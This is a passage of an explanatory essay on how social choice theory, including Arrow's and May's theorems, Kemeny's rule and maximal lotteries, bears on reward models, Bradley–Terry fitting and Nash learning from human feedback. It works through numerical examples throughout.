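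The corrections apply only to responses in the training data, so a new response is scored by the weights alone, and these can be poor. In one of their examples, a single rater ranks four responses that have one feature. Minimizing the corrections gives a weight that reverses four of the six pairs, while a weight of the opposite sign would reverse only two. They therefore propose a second method that also adds a penalty when the linear part of the score orders a pair wrongly.

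They tested both methods on data from the Habermas Machine project, in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements about a question. Each trial combined 500 questions, giving 2,000 statements with 768 features each. Nobody compared statements about different questions, so only the shared weights linked one question's statements to another's, as in the style example. The table shows how often the weights alone reversed the group's preference on the training pairs.

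| Method | All pairs | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry fit | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Smallest corrections | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Smallest corrections plus a charge for errors | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The features could therefore match nearly all of these preferences, but the Bradley–Terry fit did not. Some of its errors on majority pairs might have occurred even with a separate score for each statement, because the Borda ranking can contradict a majority. But separate scores would not have reversed any unanimous pairs, so the 2.24% is evidence that linear fitting can reverse unanimous preferences in real data too.

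The comparison favours the new methods because they are designed to match majorities directly, while the Bradley–Terry fit is designed to predict the percentages. Nasipuri and colleagues also measured errors on the same pairs they used to choose the weights. With 768 weights and at most 3,000 pairs, a close match on those pairs is weak evidence that the weights would do as well on new questions.

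## Which of Arrow's conditions a reward model can give up

Any method that ranks three or more responses for every possible profile must break at least one of Arrow's conditions. The Bradley–Terry fit breaks independence, and with shared features it can also break weak Pareto. How much this matters depends on what each condition guarantees and what a developer gains by dropping it.

A model that serves everyone cannot easily give up weak Pareto or non-dictatorship. When a linear fit accidentally reverses a unanimous preference, nobody benefits. A developer might deliberately overrule raters to make the model refuse a dangerous request, but that is a reason to exclude such requests from the vote, and overruling raters doesn't help with ordinary disagreements.

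Unrestricted domain is easier to relax. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Arrow required a rule to handle every profile because we choose the rule before we know people's preferences, but developers often know something about those preferences in advance. If more than half the raters will share one ranking, as they probably will when one answer is right and each of the others has more mistakes than the last, majority rule returns that ranking and no cycle can occur. Asking raters to judge a single quality such as length can also prevent cycles by making their preferences single-peaked. However, one reward model has to score answers about arithmetic, poetry and politics, and no such restriction is plausible for all of them.

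### Independence when raters judge a shared quality

The best argument against independence is that it discards relevant evidence. Suppose responses differ in one quality that all raters care about, each label is a noisy reading of that quality, and the Bradley–Terry formula describes the noise. Then the log-odds of a over b equal the log-odds of a over c plus the log-odds of c over b, so comparisons of a and b with c are evidence about how a compares with b.

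For example, suppose five raters compare a with b, and three of them pick b. In 100 comparisons of a with c, raters pick a 70 times, and in 100 comparisons of c with b, they pick c 60 times. A rule that satisfies independence can use only the first five votes to rank a against b. The Bradley–Terry fit uses all 205 votes, scores a 1.10 higher than b, and predicts that 75% of labels would favour a. If that prediction is right, a majority of five raters would still pick b about one time in ten, so the 3-to-2 vote is weak evidence against the prediction.

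The gain grows with the number of responses, because each additional response provides another indirect comparison. If ten responses are nearly equal in quality and raters compare every pair equally often, the fit estimates the gap between any two of them as precisely as five times as many direct labels of that pair would.

The idea that votes are fallible judgements about a correct ranking is older than Arrow's theorem. According to *Condorcet's theory of voting* (1990), Condorcet believed that one choice is objectively best and another second best, and that voters sometimes misperceive which is which. He therefore used a form of maximum likelihood to look for the ranking most likely to be correct. If each voter is right about each pair with the same probability, above one half, and all the judgements are independent, the most likely ranking is the one that agrees with the most pairwise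 votes. This method is now usually called Kemeny's rule.

Suppose again that 70 of 100 raters prefer a to b, 60 prefer b to c, and 55 prefer c to a. The ranking a, b, c agrees with 70 + 60 + 45 = 175 votes, more than any other, so Kemeny's rule chooses it and places a above c, against the narrowest of the three majorities. When the majorities form a ranking, Kemeny's rule returns that ranking. Opinions about c can therefore make the rule go against a strict majority between a and b only if the majorities contain a cycle.

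Kemeny's rule also satisfies a weaker form of independence. If we keep only a run of adjacent responses from its final ranking and apply the rule again, they stay in the same order, ties aside. If a different order of those responses agreed with more votes, it would have appeared in the full ranking. Young shows in *Optimal Group Decisions* that a slight weakening of Arrow's condition characterises Condorcet's method. The Bradley–Terry fit lacks the weaker independence that Kemeny's rule satisfies, because in profile 1 it ranks b directly above a although three of five raters preferred a.

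Bradley–Terry and Kemeny's rule differ because they assume different kinds of noise. Bradley–Terry assumes that raters make fewer mistakes when the gap in quality is large, which seems more realistic. Its scores also extend to new responses through shared features, while Kemeny's rule only orders a fixed list.

### Independence when raters have different values

The estimation argument fails if nobody is mistaken. Suppose three of five raters prefer a short answer, a, to a long one, b. If the developer samples a slightly worse long answer as c, the raters will have the rankings in profile 1, and the fit will put b first. If c is instead a slightly worse short answer, they will have the rankings in profile 2, and the fit will put a first. The raters disagree about length in the same way both times, and c provides no evidence about which side is right. Yet c determines whether a or b comes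 first, and which c was sampled may have depended on what the language model tends to generate, without anyone noticing.

Young argues that if people differ in their values, a voting rule should find a fair compromise, and if they misperceive the merits of the options, it should find the ranking most likely to be correct. Young adds that the two aims can lead to the same method under suitable conditions. A developer who uses such a method doesn't always have to decide whether disagreement in the data comes from differing values or from misperception.

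Arrow's defence of independence gives developers little reason to keep it. He argued that we can't observe people's preferences about options that aren't available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Gerry Mackie's reply that the condition also excludes preferences about options that are available. In the 2000 American presidential election, independence would have made voters' opinions of Ralph Nader irrelevant to the choice between Al Gore and George W. Bush, even though Nader was on the ballot. Similarly, a developer can observe votes on c as easily as votes on a and b.

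A better defence of independence is that breaking it rewards misreporting, as in profile 1. The encyclopedia quotes Iain McLean's warning: "Take out [I] and you have gross manipulability". Manipulation could become a serious problem if a company, a political group or a model's own developer can submit thousands of votes.

Independence is probably the condition to weaken if the output must be a ranking. Conitzer and colleagues also conclude from decades of work on Arrow's theorem that a rule that uses only rankings must weaken independence to avoid dictators, oligarchies and people with vetoes. For factual questions, weakening independence makes better use of the data. For questions of value, the developer should choose how to sample and weight responses before seeing the votes, and then check whether a different sample gives the same ranking.

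### Whether choice frequencies show strength of preference

Arrow's framework uses only the order in which each person ranks the alternatives. A Bradley–Terry fit appears to recover more, because its scores have sizes as well as an order. If one rater answered the same question many times and picked alternative *a* in 88% of the trials, the formula would put *a*'s score about 2 above the other alternative's.

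Three assumptions are necessary to read that number as a strength of preference that we can add up across raters:

- The Bradley–Terry formula describes how the rater's choices vary.
- A stronger preference is what makes the choice more consistent. But nearly everyone may reject a response with an obvious spelling mistake that they hardly mind, while only 60% notice a wrong drug dose that matters a great deal.
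- The same frequency means the same strength for different people. A careful rater with a mild preference may pick a 95% of the time, while a hurried one who cares more picks it 60% of the time.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Amartya Sen found that measuring the strength of each person's preferences doesn't avoid Arrow's impossibility unless we can also compare those strengths between people.

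Even if all three assumptions hold, pooled labels may not show which response has the higher average value. Halpern and colleagues explain that this happens whenever choice probabilities are not linear in the difference in value. Suppose one fifth of raters choose a over b 90% of the time, and the rest choose b 60% of the time. The pooled labels split evenly, since 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5. But the formula gives the first group a preference of 2.20 for a and the second a preference of 0.41 for b, so a leads by 0.12 on average. If we swap a and b, the labels still split evenly, but b has the higher average.

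Asking each rater twice wouldn't separate these two populations, because in both, 29% would pick a twice and 29% would pick b twice. With three independent answers per rater, about 20% in the first population would pick a every time and 17% would pick b every time, and these figures would be reversed in the second. Real raters may remember their first answer, which would invalidate the test.

Other data could help. Halpern and colleagues describe models in which two comparisons per rater are enough to reveal the whole distribution of preferences, if values are linear in the features of the responses and some further conditions hold. They also mention asking raters to pick the best of three responses and recording how long they take to decide.

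### Grades instead of comparisons

Another way to collect more information is to have raters grade each response separately. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ranking responses by their median grade meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades, when the number of raters is odd and at least three. Independence holds because the order of responses a and b depends only on their grades, and sorting by median grade can't create a cycle.

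The three raters in the sleep example might give these grades:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Excellent | Good | Terrible |
| Rater 2 | Acceptable | Excellent | Good |
| Rater 3 | Poor | Terrible | Acceptable |
| Median | Acceptable | Good | Acceptable |

The rankings are the same as before, but b now comes first, because rater 3 dislikes all three responses and the others don't.

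This works only if raters use the words in the same way. If rater 3 is a harsh marker, and would have written "excellent" for c, "good" for a and "acceptable" for b on a more generous day, then all three medians become "good" and the responses tie. The encyclopedia cites a proof by Michael Morreau that a result much like Arrow's impossibility theorem holds when people may have very different thresholds for each grade. Chatbot Arena avoids this by using two-way votes.

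Medians have a practical advantage over averages, which a rater can shift by exaggerating. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one rater thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and two others give it 6. If the first rater reports 0 instead of 3, the average falls from 5 to 4, closer to the score that rater wants, but the median stays at 6.

### Giving up the single ranking

The remaining condition is ordering, which requires a complete and transitive ranking. One modest change is to require transitivity only for strict preferences, so that a can tie with c and c with b while a is above b. The two-rater rule in Arrow's 1950 proof is an example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Allan Gibbard's proof that, with Arrow's other conditions in place, every such rule is an oligarchy, meaning that some group gets its way whenever its members agree, and each member can veto any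 collective preference against their own. If the group includes hundreds of raters, nearly every contested pair will tie, and if it is small, a few people hold all the vetoes.

A more promising change is to specify how often the model should write each response instead of ranking the responses. This suits language models because they already generate text partly at random.

A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities that no other response, or mixture of responses, can beat by majority on average. To find one, we use the margin between each pair, which is the share of raters who prefer the first response minus the share who prefer the second. In the sleep example, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by a margin of one third. Suppose the model writes each response a third of the time. Against a, it draws a and ties, draws b and loses by one third, or draws c and wins by one third, so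 the average margin is zero. The same is true against b and c. Any other mixture loses to something. If the model writes a half of the time and b and c a quarter each, its average margin against c is

1/2 × (−1/3) + 1/4 × (1/3) + 1/4 × 0 = −1/12.

The maximal lottery is therefore one third each.

The Bradley–Terry fit gives these three responses equal scores, so training on these scores doesn't change how often the model writes each one. If the starting model wrote *a* 80% of the time and each of the others 10%, the trained model would too, even though raters would prefer a model that always wrote *c* over this one by 62% to 38%.

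The maximal lottery always picks a response that beats every other by majority, so it would pick a in both profiles 1 and 2, while the Bradley–Terry fit switched between b and a. Adding an exact copy of a response doesn't change the other responses' chances of being picked, but according to Halpern and colleagues, adding a near copy can change the lottery, however close the copy is.

When the margins are unequal, a maximal lottery can also make a response less likely after it gains supporters. With majorities of 70 to 30 for a over b, 60 to 40 for b over c, and 55 to 45 for c over a, the maximal lottery is 2/7 for a, 1/7 for b and 4/7 for c. Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. If a's majority over b grows to 90 to 10, the probability of a falls from 29% to 18%, and that of c rises from 57% to 73%. This is contrary to the idea behind May's positive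 responsiveness.

### Nash learning from human feedback

There are far too many possible responses to list all their margins, so Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to whole language models. Halpern and colleagues describe the method, which replaces the reward model with a preference model:

1. The developer trains a preference model that takes a prompt and two responses and predicts what share of raters would pick the first. Since it looks at both responses together, it can represent a cycle.
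2. Two versions of the language model answer the same prompts, and the preference model judges which answers raters would prefer.
3. Training looks for a version that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent. In practice, the model plays against opponents built from its own earlier versions.
4. A penalty keeps both players close to the starting model, and with this penalty the game has exactly one equilibrium.

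For one prompt, a short list of responses and no penalty, the equilibrium is the maximal lottery.

A developer who gives up scores loses the convenience of a single number for sorting eight drafts or filtering out bad ones, and a cycle can make the choice among drafts depend on which others are in the batch. Users may also get different answers to the same question, although Conitzer and colleagues suggest this could be fairer on controversial topics than always giving the same one.

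### How much satisfaction each method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare the two approaches by how satisfied raters are on average. They assume that each rater privately values every response at a number from 0 to 1 and chooses between x and y by a Bradley–Terry formula of their own:

P(x beats y) = σ(γ × (u(x) − u(y))).

Here u is the rater's value, and γ, which is the same for everyone, measures how consistently raters choose the response they value more. The developer has unlimited labels for a single prompt and can train the model to the exact optimum. A method's distortion is the highest average value any allowed model could achieve divided by the average value the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations, so a distortion of 1 would be perfect.

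The main results use the quantity

D = (γ/2) × (1 + e^(−γ)) / (1 − e^(−γ)).

| Method | Distortion with no limit on changing the starting model | Distortion with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | D | D |
| Reward-based training | More than D, at most D² | Can grow exponentially with γ |

Gölz and colleagues give an example in which a rater picks the worst possible response over the best in 1% of comparisons. Then γ is about 4.6 and D is about 2.34, so Nash learning is guaranteed at least 43% of the best possible average. Without a limit, the guarantee for reward-based training is D², or about 5.5, so it achieves at least 18% of that average. The same guarantee holds for direct preference optimisation, which is equivalent to reward-based training in this setting.

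No method can guarantee better than D when each rater gives one label and there are many responses. To see why, suppose 2.3% of raters value response a at 1 and everything else at 0, and the rest value a at 0 and everything else at 0.01. With γ at 4.6, every pair of responses gets an even split, so the labels don't distinguish a from the other responses. Yet a's average value is 0.023, which is 2.34 times the 0.0098 average of every other response. A preference 100 times as strong shifts a rater's choices only about 43 times as much, because the logistic curve flattens.

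The larger failure of reward-based training comes from comparing responses that the model will rarely write. We can illustrate the argument of Gölz and colleagues with numbers, again with γ at 4.6:

| | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of raters | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| 5% of raters | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Response c is by far the best, but suppose the starting model almost never writes it and the limit on changing the model keeps c rare, so the choice is effectively between a and b. When raters compare those two directly, about 70% of labels favour a. But if c appears in the comparison data 100 times as often as either, the scores of a and b depend almost entirely on how they do against c. Response b beats c 5.9% of the time and a only 5.1%, so b gets the higher score. Reward-based training therefore shifts the model towards b, even though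 b's average value is about a quarter of a's. Nash learning uses the direct comparison and chooses a.

If the developer can also correlate the choice of alternatives, so that some are paired much more often than chance, the distortion of reward-based training has no upper limit, even for a fixed γ. Gölz and colleagues raise this concern about Chatbot Arena, which fits the same kind of scores and deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

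These results favour Nash learning, but they concern worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues did not train any models. The exponential failure arises only when the comparison data differs sharply from what the starting model writes, and Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the two match. The matching case matters because developers often collect comparisons on outputs of the model they are about to train. The theory also does not cover generalisation to new prompts, where a preference model could make mistakes just as a reward model could.

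Average value is also a debatable goal. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half of people and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but many would choose the first because it leaves nobody badly off. Putting everyone's values on the same scale from 0 to 1 also assumes that values can be compared between people, which Arrow rejected.

### Separate rewards for separate groups

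The developer can avoid some conflicts by training a separate reward model for each kind of user. If the three raters in the sleep example represent three kinds of user, each kind could get the answers it likes. Each user is then a dictator over their own answers, which seems harmless when the choice is how long sleep advice should be.

Most proposals group raters by demographics or past choices. Halpern and colleagues also describe fitting a small collection of reward models directly, so that the share of models preferring one response to another matches the share of raters who do. In the sleep example, three reward models with the rankings a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b would match every 2-to-1 vote exactly, which no single reward model could do. Matching the votes doesn't always identify the real groups. If every pair splits evenly, raters could be split equally between two opposite rankings or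 among all six.

A developer with several reward models can show the user several answers, look for a statement that all the groups accept, let users choose, or pick a model at random each time. Only some of these avoid collective choice. If everyone must get the same answer, the developer has to combine the groups' rankings, and Arrow's theorem applies to the groups as it did to individual raters, as well as within any group whose members disagree.

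Personal reward models go further, but most users provide few ratings, so developers must estimate each person's tastes from patterns shared with others. Halpern and colleagues warn that this may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. Conitzer and colleagues add that separate systems could divide people unnecessarily or conflict with one another, and that some institutions, such as a national government, may need one system for everybody.

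The approach is also unsuitable when an answer affects people other than the user. Someone who wants instructions for making a nerve agent shouldn't get them, even if their personal reward model scores those instructions highly.

### Decisions that really have two options

A developer who only has to choose between two models doesn't need a ranking or a score. Suppose a company must choose which of two finished versions of a model to release, and each person in the relevant group can try both and vote for one. With only two alternatives, a company that accepts May's four conditions should follow the majority. But it may not accept all four. For example, it might want more than a bare majority before replacing a model that already works well.

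People need to vote on the release itself. Adding up votes on separate prompts can give a different answer, as in this example with five users who each care equally about three topics:

| | Coding | Health | Poetry | Better on most topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | New | Old | Old | Old |
| User 2 | Old | New | Old | Old |
| User 3 | Old | Old | New | Old |
| User 4 | New | New | New | New |
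| User 5 | New | New | New | New |
| Majority | New | New | New | Old |

The new model wins every topic by 3 to 2 and gets nine of the 15 votes, but three of the five users are better off with the old one on most topics. May's theorem supports majority rule whether the company counts votes on each topic or counts users by which model is better for them on most topics, so the company has to decide which to count.

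The two finalists must also have been the only serious options, or have been selected in a way that people would accept. Companies usually train many versions and narrow them down with reward models and benchmarks. If one version would beat every other by majority, it only has to reach the final to win. If the best three versions form a cycle, whoever picks the finalists can pick the winner. The final vote would be fair between the finalists, but it would not show that people preferred the winner to the version left out.

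The same problem can arise over time. Suppose a company keeps its current model until a majority prefers a new one. In a cycle like the sleep example, c replaces a, b replaces c, and then a is resubmitted and replaces b. After three releases, users have the model they started with, even though each vote had two options and a clear majority.
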